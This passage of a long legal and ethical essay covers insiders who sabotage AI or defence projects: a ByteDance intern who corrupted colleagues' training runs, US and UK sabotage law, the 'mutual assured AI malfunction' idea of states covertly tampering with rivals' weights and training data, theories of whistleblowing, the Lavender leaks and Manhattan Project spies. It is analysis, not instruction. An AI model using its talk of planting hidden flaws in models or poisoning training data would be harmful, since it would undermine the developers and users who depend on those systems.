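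The court awarded far less. In October 2026 ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview with Tian, reported that the court had found him in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit all his wages. He now admits he was wrong, but says he only stopped another intern's program so that other researchers could use the computing power. In a harsher, third-hand version of the interview in am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, he says he thought his colleagues' projects were less valuable than his and corrupted their training to get more computing power for himself. The difference matters because colleagues soon notice a stopped program but may trust corrupted results for weeks.

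It is not clear why Wang went to prison and Tian did not. The scale of the damage may be part of the reason. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said the interference affected one research project and no online operations, and called rumours about 8,000 chips and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated. The employers also responded differently. Wang's went to the police, while ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university and sued only after he kept denying responsibility. Tian's new AI company has since raised nearly $30 million.

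### The federal sabotage statutes

Four sections of Title 18 create the American offences that bear most directly on an AI developer. They cover damaging defence material and making defective defence material, in wartime and in peacetime. The table follows GovInfo's text of section 2153 and the U.S. Code's *18 USC 2154*, *18 USC 2155* and *18 USC 2156*.

| Section | When it applies | The act | State of mind | Maximum |
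|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2153 | War or a declared national emergency | Wilfully damaging war material, premises or utilities | Intends to obstruct the war or defence activities of the United States or an ally in the war, or has reason to believe the act may do so | 30 years |
| 2154 | War or a declared national emergency | Wilfully making these things, or tools for making them, in a defective manner | The same as for section 2153 | 30 years |
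| 2155 | Any time | Wilfully damaging national-defence material, premises or utilities | Intends to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| 2156 | Any time | Wilfully making these things, or tools for making them, in a defective manner | The same as for section 2155 | 10 years |

All four also cover attempts, so a defect that testers catch before delivery can still be a crime.

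In 2001, Congress raised the maximum peacetime sentence for damaging defence material from ten years to 20, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The maximum for making such material defective stayed at ten years, which is odd because a flaw built in from the start may be harder to find and do more harm.

Violations of the wartime sections are easier to prove because "reason to believe" is enough. Dozens of national emergencies are in force, mostly as a basis for economic sanctions, so a prosecutor could argue that these sections apply almost all the time. The Tenth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Bishop* (1977). It overturned the conviction of a man accused of dynamiting power lines in Colorado in 1969, because prosecutors had relied on an emergency that President Truman declared during the Korean War.

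### Are weights "material"?

Section 2151, as reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, defines "national-defense material" to include livestock, timber, food and water as well as weapons and ammunition. It also covers "all other articles of whatever description" that are intended for, adapted to or suitable for use in national defence, along with any part or ingredient of them.

A model that an engineer has adapted for target selection easily fits most of this, but it may not count as "articles", because everything on the list is physical. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code, partly because the code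 was not "goods" under the law on stolen property. Courts are also supposed to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Prosecutors could answer that the saboteur damaged the computers. A server in a military data centre no longer does its job if it runs a corrupted model, and a server is certainly an article. New York's highest court accepted a related argument in a later case against the same programmer, ruling in 2018 that code stored on a hard drive has a physical form. No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are national-defence material. The prosecution's argument is probably stronger for weights already installed on a military system than for a copy on the developer's own servers.

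### Two break-ins by peace activists

The harder thing to prove is usually intent to obstruct the national defence. Two cases about nuclear protesters show what it requires.

In November 1984, Carl Kabat and three other Christian activists attacked a nuclear missile silo in Missouri with a rented jackhammer. They damaged radar devices, cables, locks and the concrete lid over the missile, which would cost an estimated $29,000 to repair. Then they sat down, held hands and sang until the guards came. A fifth activist, Martin Holladay, did about $1,100 of damage at another silo on the first day of their trial. Juries convicted all five of sabotage, and a judge gave Kabat two consecutive nine-year sentences, one of them for damaging government property.

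In *United States of America v. Carl Kabat* (Eighth Circuit, 1986), the activists argued on appeal that they had not meant to harm the national defence, since disarmament would make the country safer. The judges rejected this. They took "national defense" to mean the country's actual capacity to wage war and resist attack, regardless of what a citizen thinks would protect it better. The activists wished to save lives, but they still intended to disable a missile, just as someone who breaks into a house to steal money for the poor still intends to steal. The court added that a saboteur need not be hostile to the country. When Congress passed the original wartime law in 1918, it worried at least as much about violence during strikes as about foreign agents.

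Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, had more success. In July 2012 they cut through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. They painted slogans, splashed blood, struck a corner of the uranium building with small hammers and offered bread to the guard who found them. They caused about $8,000 in damage, and the site closed for 15 days while the government investigated its security. After the three refused to plead guilty to trespass and property damage, prosecutors replaced the trespass charge with sabotage. A jury convicted them, and according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Rice received 35 months in prison and the men 62 months each.

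In *USA v. Megan Rice* (Sixth Circuit, 2015), usually known as *United States v. Walli*, the appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions but left those for property damage in place. It held that prosecutors must show that the accused meant to impair the nation's capacity to fight or defend itself, or knew that this was practically certain to result. Closing Y-12 for a week was not enough without evidence that the closure would weaken the armed forces. Rice had said she wanted to "begin the work of disarmament", but the court treated that as her motive, distinct from her intent in hanging the banners, which was to protest.

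Whether damage counts as sabotage therefore depends largely on what the damaged thing does. The Sixth Circuit said that slashing a fighter jet's tyres is sabotage if the jet is at a base in Alaska, but not if it is in an air force museum. Kabat had attacked a missile that crews had to be able to launch within 15 minutes of an order, and he testified that his group had done everything it could to make the weapon unusable.

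Judge Danny Boggs dissented in the Y-12 case because he thought the majority had invented an exception for small amounts of harm. He argued that someone who destroys a load of artillery shells at the factory commits sabotage even if the army has plenty of others. He is right that the statute sets no minimum amount of harm. But the majority's distinction between protesting at a weapons plant and disabling a weapon is sensible. Without it, almost any illegal protest at a defence site could carry 20 years in prison.

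### Why a hidden defect is closer to sabotage

If the engineer adds a flaw that makes the targeting model overlook a certain kind of vehicle, the flaw achieves nothing unless the model fails, so a jury could easily infer that she wanted it to fail. The Y-12 protesters, by contrast, could make their point even if the plant kept working. Hiding the flaw makes her position worse. The protesters waited for the guards, who could see the damage, but officers would keep relying on her model until something went wrong.

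Section 2156 is the natural charge, since she is making the system defective. If she corrupts a model the military already uses, section 2155 fits better. She could say she wanted to protect civilians, but after *Kabat* a court would probably treat that as a motive. She has a better argument if the model was an early prototype that no unit used. Even then, prosecutors need only show that she wanted to weaken the armed forces or knew that her act was practically certain to have some such effect eventually, even if it caused no immediate harm.

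An engineer who corrupts the model to take revenge on her manager might have a defense to the sabotage charge, but not a reliable one. In 1983 a military court cleared an airman named Johnson of sabotage after he had put bolts in the engines of two aircraft because he was angry about a reprimand. The Eighth Circuit contrasted people like him with the missile activists, who chose their target because of its military purpose. The engineer could likewise argue that she lacked the required intent, while one who opposes the targeting has practically admitted it. However, the Sixth Circuit cites a 1987 decision, apparently in the same airman's case, in which the highest military court called his conduct sabotage. A briefing two weeks earlier had given him every reason to expect the damage. Even if the sabotage charge fails, the engineer still faces the computer-damage charge.

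### Britain's broader damage and narrower purpose

British law avoids the problem with "articles" because Part 1 of the National Security Act 2023 defines an "asset" to include intangible things, electronic systems and information. "Damage" includes alteration, interference and loss of reliability, even if temporary. A change that makes a model slightly less accurate would clearly count as damage. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it, and must act for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

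But the UK sabotage offence also requires the foreign power condition to be met, so an engineer who corrupts a British army model purely for reasons of conscience has not committed it. The American statutes have no such requirement and would cover her. The UK government's factsheet *Sabotage* says that the offence is not aimed at legitimate protest and that the attorney general must approve any prosecution.

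An engineer acting alone would more likely face a charge under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, a program or data. The usual maximum is ten years, but it rises to life imprisonment if the act causes serious damage to national security or creates a significant risk of it. She could face the same maximum sentence without any foreign connection, though prosecutors would have to prove much more serious harm.

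### When a government wants the sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, and calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

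The argument is that if one state comes close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals face either domination or, if the developer loses control of the AI, a disaster that affects them too. They would rather disable the project than accept either, and they probably could, since data centres are large, visible and vulnerable. A state that expects its project to be disabled will hold back. In this account, rivals would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centres. Covert sabotage could include insiders tampering with weights or training data.

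State sabotage of a rival's AI research has been compared to nuclear deterrence, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack everyone can see. A state sabotaging AI research would have to act first, on uncertain intelligence about how far its rival has got. Covert sabotage also won't deter a rival that mistakes it for an ordinary technical failure.

Even if governments adopted the idea, it would not protect an insider they recruited, because it concerns how states might treat each other and wouldn't change the criminal law of the country where she works. Section 2155 applies to "whoever" commits the act, and a foreign government can't authorise anyone to damage property in the United States. A developer's employee also lacks the immunity from prosecution that a diplomat may have.

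Even in open war, the law gives a saboteur little protection. In 1942, German submarines landed eight saboteurs on the American coast. One of them, Herbert Haupt, claimed American citizenship, but the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Quirin* (1942) that this did not spare him a military trial. The government executed him and five others.

Recruitment would make the engineer's legal position worse. Messages from a foreign official would help American prosecutors prove what she intended, and could support a separate charge of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. In Britain they would help satisfy the foreign power condition. Section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023* also criminalises "conduct of any kind" intended to help a foreign intelligence service with activities connected to Britain, and section 18 covers preparing for sabotage before any damage occurs. An engineer in Beijing who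 took instructions from American intelligence could expect no more leniency from a Chinese court.

### Slow work, bad work and deliberate defects

An engineer who openly refuses a task commits none of these offences, nor does one who is tired, careless or not very good at the job. The difficult cases involve people who pretend to cooperate. During the Second World War, America's intelligence service advised workers in occupied Europe to work slowly and hold long meetings, so slow work can be sabotage in the everyday sense, but the legal position depends on what the worker does.

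Say the engineer has to check the labels on a set of satellite images before her employer uses them to train the targeting model.

1. She dislikes the project and takes six weeks over a four-week job. Her employer can fire her, but working slowly does not in itself damage anything or make it defective.
2. She works ten hours a week and records 40, which her employer bills to the Pentagon. This can be fraud, whatever the quality of her work.
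3. She notices wrong labels and says nothing. The American sabotage statutes punish people who damage things or make them badly, so silence alone fits them poorly. If she signs a report to the Pentagon stating that she has checked every label, she may have committed the separate crime of making a false statement.
4. She changes correct labels to wrong ones so that the model will miss real targets. This is probably computer damage, and if she means to weaken the military's use of the model, it is also close to the core of section 2156.

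British law is stricter about the third situation if a foreign state is involved. In an example from the UK government, a contractor at a nuclear energy company commits sabotage by failing to carry out compulsory safety procedures, on a foreign power's instructions, which leads to a shutdown.

A deliberate error in the labels may look exactly like an accidental one, so a prosecutor would search for messages, a pattern in the errors or attempts to hide them. If an engineer has told her managers that she opposes the project and then makes an honest mistake, they may suspect that she made it on purpose. Until they reassign her, she would be wise to have a colleague check her work and to report her own errors quickly.

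## Ethical tests for refusal, civil disobedience and whistleblowing

Courts usually treat an insider's moral reasons as a motive, which may shorten her sentence but seldom clears her. Philosophers ask whether those reasons can make the act right. Most of their accounts list conditions that a colleague or an official can use as tests. Few of these philosophers had AI developers in mind, so some of the tests need adjusting.

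### Refusing an order and appealing to the public

The standard account comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he assumes a "nearly just" society, meaning a democracy that most citizens rightly accept but that still commits some serious injustices. People who engage in civil disobedience there argue to the majority that a law or policy violates principles of justice the majority itself holds, so they can't rely only on their religion or private morality. They may break an unrelated law, such as the law of trespass, to make the point.

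Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech. The protesters give fair notice, act openly and accept the legal consequences. They don't have to agree that they deserve punishment, and they may contest the charge in court. Strangers can't easily tell a sincere protester from a selfish one, and a willingness to accept punishment helps convince them that a protester is sincere.

He sets three conditions:

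1. The injustice is substantial and clear, preferably a violation of basic liberties or of equal opportunity.
2. The protesters have made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed. They needn't have tried every legal means, and in extreme cases they may not have to begin with legal means at all.
3. If many groups have equally good cases, they may need to limit their protests so that the total doesn't undermine a just constitution.

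The first condition excludes most disputes about economic policy, because reasonable people interpret complicated evidence differently. The same reasoning counts against an engineer who wants to block a road to protest a targeting model that makes slightly more mistakes than human analysts.

Rawls defines conscientious refusal as disobeying a direct legal order or official command. The person who refuses isn't trying to persuade anyone, and her reasons may be religious. The authorities know what she has done. If she hides it, Rawls calls it "conscientious evasion". His example is people who secretly broke laws on returning escaped slaves, which suggests that he didn't think covert disobedience was always wrong.

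He discusses when refusal is justified mainly in the context of war. A soldier may refuse an order if he reasonably and conscientiously believes that it plainly violates the moral rules on how to fight. The soldier's duty not to become the agent of grave injustice then outweighs his duty to obey, and he doesn't have to carry out the order while he waits for an appeal. A citizen may also refuse to serve in a war with unjust aims. If unjust orders are likely enough, refusing may even be a duty.

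This supports the selective objectors whom the Supreme Court ruled against in *Gillette* the same year. Rawls thought that states found it easy to exempt pacifists because pacifism would never attract many people. Widespread refusal to fight in one unjust war might make that war impossible to continue, which he considered a reason to welcome such refusal.

An engineer who declines her manager's assignment has less to justify than Rawls's soldier who refuses an order, because a manager's instruction isn't a legal command. At most she is breaking a contract that she could end by resigning. Staff who occupy their employer's offices are breaking the law. Their protest fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience if they want to change government policy, but less well if they only want the company to drop a customer.

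### Is there a right to disobey?

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished between whether it is right to break a law and whether someone has a right to break it. He pointed out that a right protects people even when they use it badly, as the right to vote includes the right to vote for a terrible candidate. A right to civil disobedience would therefore protect racists who broke the law for their cause as fully as it protected their opponents.

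Raz concluded that people have a right to civil disobedience only in a state that denies them a fair share of political influence, so nobody has one in a liberal state. On this view, an American engineer has no right to break the law to change defence policy, because she can vote, campaign and lobby. Her act could still be right if the cause is good enough and the act does more good than harm, but she can't defend it by saying that she was sincere or followed the proper steps.

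Raz also doubted that legal protest is always better than illegal protest, since a lawful strike by ambulance drivers may do more harm than a petty crime. He was more sympathetic to people whom the law would force to act against their convictions, and accepted that they have a limited right to refuse. A Portuguese-language article, *A desobediência civil como um direito* (2023), argues that answering Raz would require rebuilding Rawls's account as a theory of resistance.

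Raz's distinction is useful when someone defends a leak by saying that the leaker "had a right" to speak. If she had that right, it would not matter much what she revealed; otherwise, her defenders have to show that this particular disclosure was worth making.

### Does openness show sincerity?

In *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (2012), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee challenges a view that liberal philosophers have tended to hold, that a private objector deserves more protection than a protester because the objector only wants to avoid doing wrong herself. In her book *Conscience and Conviction*, published the same year, Brownlee argues that a person with a sincere moral conviction acts consistently with it, judges other people by the same standard, doesn't try to avoid the consequences of holding it, and is willing to explain it to others. A protester who breaks the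 law in public usually meets all four conditions, while someone who quietly avoids a task may meet only the first.

Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, also applies the idea to criminal law, arguing that courts could excuse some non-violent climate activists because of the demands of their convictions. She thinks the excuse suits them better than it suits many objectors, because they are "willing to be seen" and to take the risks. According to the Diversity Reading List, a guide for philosophy teachers, Brownlee holds that civil disobedients have a moral right not to be punished, even when punishing them would be justifiable.

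Her argument works well against an engineer who avoids a weapons project by pretending to be busy, but less well against one who tells her manager exactly why she refuses and loses her job. The second engineer has shown her manager her conviction and suffered for it, even if her refusal is never made public. Publicity can also bring rewards, such as admiration or a better job, so it is useful evidence of sincerity but not proof. Raz gives sincerity so little weight because a sincere belief can still be false.

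### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The best-known test for disclosing a company's wrongdoing comes from Richard De George, a business ethicist. He developed it in about 1980 while considering the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, describes it as the standard framework in business ethics. It has five conditions:

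1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to its employees or the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate supervisor about it.
3. If the supervisor did nothing, she has exhausted the internal channels, going as far as the board if necessary.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

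An employee who meets the first three conditions may go public, and she must if she also meets the other two. The reasoning is that people ought to prevent serious harm to others but don't have to ruin themselves in an attempt that will probably fail. Oddly, De George asks for documents only when disclosure is a duty. An engineer with no written evidence could therefore be free to accuse her employer publicly, although a mistaken accusation can do a lot of damage.

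In 1996 the American philosopher Michael Davis argued that this account doesn't fit what whistleblowers do. They often suffer badly, which is hard to explain if their duty is only to prevent harm when they can do so without great sacrifice. They usually fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes it has already happened. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, opposed the launch of *Challenger* in January 1986 because he feared that cold weather would stop the rubber seals from working. His managers overruled him and seven astronauts died. It was too late to save them when he testified to the presidential commission, yet many people think he would have been wrong to keep quiet.

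Davis's explanation is complicity, meaning moral responsibility for a wrong that others commit and to which one contributes. He argued that a person must disclose what she knows if:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out;
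- she has good grounds for both beliefs, and they are true.

This gives the engineer who built a targeting model a stronger duty than a colleague who only overheard the same facts. It also explains why resigning may not be enough, since her code will still be used to choose targets after she leaves. In *Obligatory whistleblowing* (2019), the philosopher Eric Boot extends the idea of complicity to civil servants who know of government wrongdoing.

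Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the famous cases. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, could help prevent another accident. The colleague at lunch is also a hard case for Davis's account. If she is the only person who can stop a disaster, it would be strange to say she has no duty to try just because she didn't contribute to it. She may well have a duty to prevent harm, independent of any complicity. An engineer can have both reasons to speak, so the two theories conflict only if each is meant to explain every case.

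### Who may reveal a state secret?

Revealing a government's secrets raises a problem that revealing a company's does not, because voters have chosen the officials who decide what to keep secret. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), accepts that the usual checks on those officials work badly. Lawmakers and judges often lack the information to assess the harm a disclosure would do, so they defer to the executive. But a leaker is even less accountable. If she decides what to publish, Sagar writes in a sentence Boot quotes, "vital decisions on matters of national security are effectively being made by private actors".

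Sagar therefore sets strict conditions. According to a summary of his chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, the secret information must clearly reveal wrongdoing that poses an immediate and serious threat to the public interest. The official must try in good faith to limit the harm to national security, and must identify herself so that the public can judge whether she is acting from self-interest or partisan feeling.

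In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Candice Delmas (2015) agrees that leaking state secrets needs a special justification in a democracy. She rejects most of the explanations she considers for what is wrong with it. A broken promise can't be the whole problem, because a promise to conceal a murder isn't binding. Disloyalty can't be either, since some leakers act from love of their country. She also thinks governments exaggerate the harm.

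The real problem, she argues, is "political vigilantism". The leaker crosses the boundary that a legitimate state has drawn around its secrets, in order to challenge how the state uses its power. Delmas contrasts her with a spy, who tries to weaken the institutions that the state needs to protect itself. Three considerations can justify the leaker:

1. The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
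2. She has tried lawful ways to make the information public, unless she has reason to think them useless.
3. She takes serious precautions against harm, for example by removing names and choosing a careful recipient.

Someone might object that a duty of secrecy is "exclusionary", Raz's term for a duty that rules out acting on one's own weighing of the reasons. Delmas replies that most people accept exceptions to the duty to obey the law, which is supposed to have the same kind of authority. She also draws on Brownlee's argument that the written rules of a job are too general to fit every situation, so the moral purpose of the job should come first when they conflict.

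Delmas is less convincing when she says that her second and third conditions leave almost no risk of misguided leaks. The leaker herself decides whether official channels are useless and which details are safe to publish. A leaker who is wrong about what the public ought to know may be wrong about these things too.

Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, proposes three similar conditions for a court to apply: the disclosure must serve the public interest, be a last resort and cause minimal harm. If the disclosure fails the first condition, the accused has no defence. If it meets the first but fails either of the others, the accused would probably get a lighter sentence instead of an acquittal. Boot defines the public interest as the interests everyone shares as a member of the public, which may differ from what most people want.

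Boot also distinguishes leaking from civil disobedience. People who block a road to protest a policy leave the government to decide whether to change it, whereas a leaker reverses the decision to keep something secret as soon as she publishes it. Partly for this reason, Boot calls leaking classified information a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it is wrong unless something outweighs it. Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, answers that whistleblowing could just as easily be called *pro tanto* right, and that both labels are mistakes. Boot's label puts the burden of proof on the leaker before anyone has looked at what she revealed.

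In *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), the political theorist Michael Walzer treats a leak as a moral risk that fellow citizens can judge only afterwards. He thinks a person's conscience may be enough to justify her refusal to fight, but not a decision that affects many other people. He thinks an insider should expose an operation that is "clearly illegal or monstrously immoral". In other cases, he asks whether the insider is a good worrier, someone who has thought hard about what she doesn't know.

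Walzer counts a leak as civil disobedience only if the insider has tried to convince a superior, acts under her own name, and chooses a recipient whose conduct she can reasonably trust. He approves of Edward Snowden's choice of The Guardian and The Washington Post for documents on American surveillance, but not of Chelsea Manning's choice of WikiLeaks. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Allison Stanger both criticised Walzer's article, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018). Feaver thought Walzer too willing to defend whistleblowers, while Stanger thought him not willing enough.

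### Four disagreements

| Question | Stricter answer | More permissive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the leaker accept punishment? | Walzer: yes, though a mild one if the wrong she exposed was grave | Delmas: no. Boot: a court should acquit her if she meets all three conditions |
| May she stay anonymous? | Walzer and Sagar: no | Delmas: yes, because of the likely retaliation |
| Must she try official channels that can't help? | Walzer: she must at least have tried a superior | Delmas: no, if she has reason to think they are useless |
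| May she override a democratic decision? | Sagar: only to expose clear wrongdoing that poses an immediate and serious threat | Delmas: also to expose a lawful policy that the public ought to debate |

The disagreement about punishment is partly about its purpose. Rawls's protester accepts punishment to show that she is sincere. Delmas answers that other sacrifices, such as Snowden's exile in Russia, can also show sincerity. Her answer doesn't address Walzer's reason, which is that people think harder before leaking if they expect to be punished. That is a good argument for keeping leaks illegal, but a weaker one for punishing someone after a court has found that her leak was justified, since the fear of failing to convince the court would already make most people cautious.

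Sagar's demand that sources name themselves is more reasonable for testimony than for documents. Readers can judge a genuine contract without knowing who sent it to a reporter. But if the reporter receives only a description of what happened inside a secret unit, its value depends largely on whether the source is honest and was in a position to know. An anonymous source can reduce this problem by letting the reporter verify their identity in private.

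On official channels, Delmas relies on the experience of Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency (NSA) official who complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. After he later gave unclassified information to a newspaper reporter, prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before trial. Other NSA staff who complained internally also suffered retaliation, so Snowden had reason to expect the same. But most unhappy employees can persuade themselves that complaining is pointless. A careful insider would look for evidence about the particular channel, such as what happened to the last person who used it.

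The argument about democracy depends on what voters have decided. Walzer notes that a military operation often becomes something the legislature never approved. If voters don't know that a programme exists, a leaker can hardly override their decision to have it. She does override their elected officials' decision to keep it secret. But voters can still choose to continue the programme once she has revealed it, so she leaves them with more power over the policy than they had before.

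### The Lavender disclosures

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'*, in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described an AI system that the Israeli army had used to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All had served during the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets, according to the text republished by iSideWith, a voter-information website. +972 also shared their accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

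The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely and did not require officers to check why it had marked someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home with their families, according to Democracy Now!. Sources also said the army had been willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant.

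The army disputed much of this. It confirmed using AI but said that the output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and denied using AI to identify terrorists. The officers called the human check a "rubber stamp" and put the system's error rate at about 10%. At that rate, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, though the army did not bomb everyone on the list. Outsiders couldn't check either account against the army's records.

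The six may not all have been protesting, either. One told The Guardian that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have spoken to explain the system or even to defend it, so the tests below apply best to those who thought the killing was wrong.

Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public act, so the officers' secret action does not qualify. His account of refusal applies to each officer's earlier decision whether to approve the targets. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who had 20 seconds and knew of a 10% error rate could reasonably have believed that his orders plainly violated this rule, and he could have refused immediately. Rawls's theory assumes a nearly just society, which is doubtful here because the people at greatest risk could not vote in Israel.

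Under Raz's test, the Israeli officers had no right to break secrecy rules for a political purpose, because they can vote and campaign. The disclosure could still be the right thing to do on its merits, which depend mainly on whether their account is accurate.

By staying anonymous, the officers avoided some of the consequences of acting on their moral convictions and did not have to answer questions in public. Brownlee could therefore excuse them less easily than an officer who had openly refused to take part.

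De George's test was made for companies, but its conditions can apply to an army. The harm was extremely serious. It isn't publicly known whether the officers complained to their superiors first, so they may not have met even his conditions for being permitted to speak publicly. Under his test they had no duty to speak, because they published no documents and could not expect one article to change how the army fought.

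Davis's account makes a duty to disclose much more likely for an officer who approved targets, because he contributed directly to any wrong. But Davis limits the duty to voluntary members, and Israel has conscription. His account therefore fits a career officer better than a reservist who was called up, though it is hard to believe that a reservist who authorised the same strikes had no duty at all.

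The disclosure fails Sagar's test because the officers didn't identify themselves. He might also say that it didn't clearly reveal wrongdoing, since the army disputed the central facts and the public had only the officers' word.

Under Walzer's test, the operation may well be immoral enough that an insider should expose it, if the officers' account is true. The officers still don't qualify as civil disobedients, because they hid their names and may not have tried to convince a superior. They chose their recipients fairly well. +972 is openly critical of Israel's occupation, but Local Call publishes in Hebrew for Israelis, whose army this is. Walzer leaves the final judgement to those citizens, who disagree.

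**Delmas.** The leak easily meets Delmas's first condition, because the public ought to know how its army decides whom to kill, even if the method is lawful. The army's leadership had approved the use of Lavender's lists, so the officers had some reason to think that complaining to commanders was useless. The possible harm is that Hamas learned something about how to avoid detection. But the commander of Unit 8200 had already described a similar system in a 2021 book, including signs that might mark someone as a militant, such as frequently changing phones. Delmas would probably consider the leak justified, and she would accept the officers' anonymity.

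The disclosure probably satisfies Boot's public-interest condition, since Israelis share an interest in knowing what their army does in their name. If a court found that the officers had ignored a channel that might have worked, Boot would favor a lighter sentence for them, but not an acquittal.

Delmas's conclusion is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't require the officers' whole account to be true. The army admitted that AI helped it find targets, and Israelis couldn't debate how much checking this use of AI required while they knew almost nothing about it. But her test covers only the disclosure, so an officer who was right to talk to a reporter in 2024 may still have been wrong to approve the strikes he described.

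## Can it be right to help the other side?

An insider who secretly gives material to a foreign government doesn't inform her own country's public, so she doesn't meet the conditions for justified whistleblowing. She might instead argue that the recipient will protect people whom her own government threatens, or that no country should hold such power alone. People have debated both defences since the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Three physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, made different choices and later explained them.

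### Rotblat, Fuchs and Hall

Joseph Rotblat, a Pole who had moved to Britain in 1939, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes him as reasoning that only the threat of retaliation would stop the Germans from using such a weapon, so the Allies needed one too, though they should never drop it. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls feeling that this betrayed an ally at a time when thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

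By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that they had invented conversations, and their chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. The Nation attributes his departure to the exclusion of the Soviets, but he gave more weight to the end of the German threat in his own account. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Those who did mostly stayed because they were curious to see whether the theory was right.

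Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942. He offered information to the Soviet Union soon after joining the British bomb project. He believed Russia was building a new world and wanted to be part of it, according to a 1950 CBS report republished by Bill Downs CBS (2017). In his confession, quoted in History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, he described using Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into "two separate compartments" so he could enjoy his friendships without fear of giving himself away.

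Fuchs later had doubts. In an extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he calls his disclosure of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done" and says that he began to hold some information back after the war. He stopped passing information in early 1949. In 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, based on his confession alone, according to The National Archives. Prosecutors had charged him under the Official Secrets Act because the Soviet Union was not legally an enemy, although Time's *Return of the Traitor* calls his offence treason.

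Theodore Hall, an American, was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos. In a 1997 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, he said he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on atomic weapons if an economic depression followed the war. He didn't admit to any specific act. But *Bombshell*, the book for which he wrote the statement, reports that in late 1944 he gave a friend a written description of implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb, and that the friend took it to a Soviet officer in New York. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb after the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

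Hall intended only "a very limited contact", to tell the Soviets that the project existed. Fuchs began with almost the same plan, but then the Soviets asked him for details. Both men ended up giving more than they had intended. An insider who means to hand over only enough to warn a rival should expect the rival to want more, and by then it can threaten to expose her. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes how Soviet officers pressed small payments on their spies, partly to be able to blackmail them later.

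### How much time the spies saved

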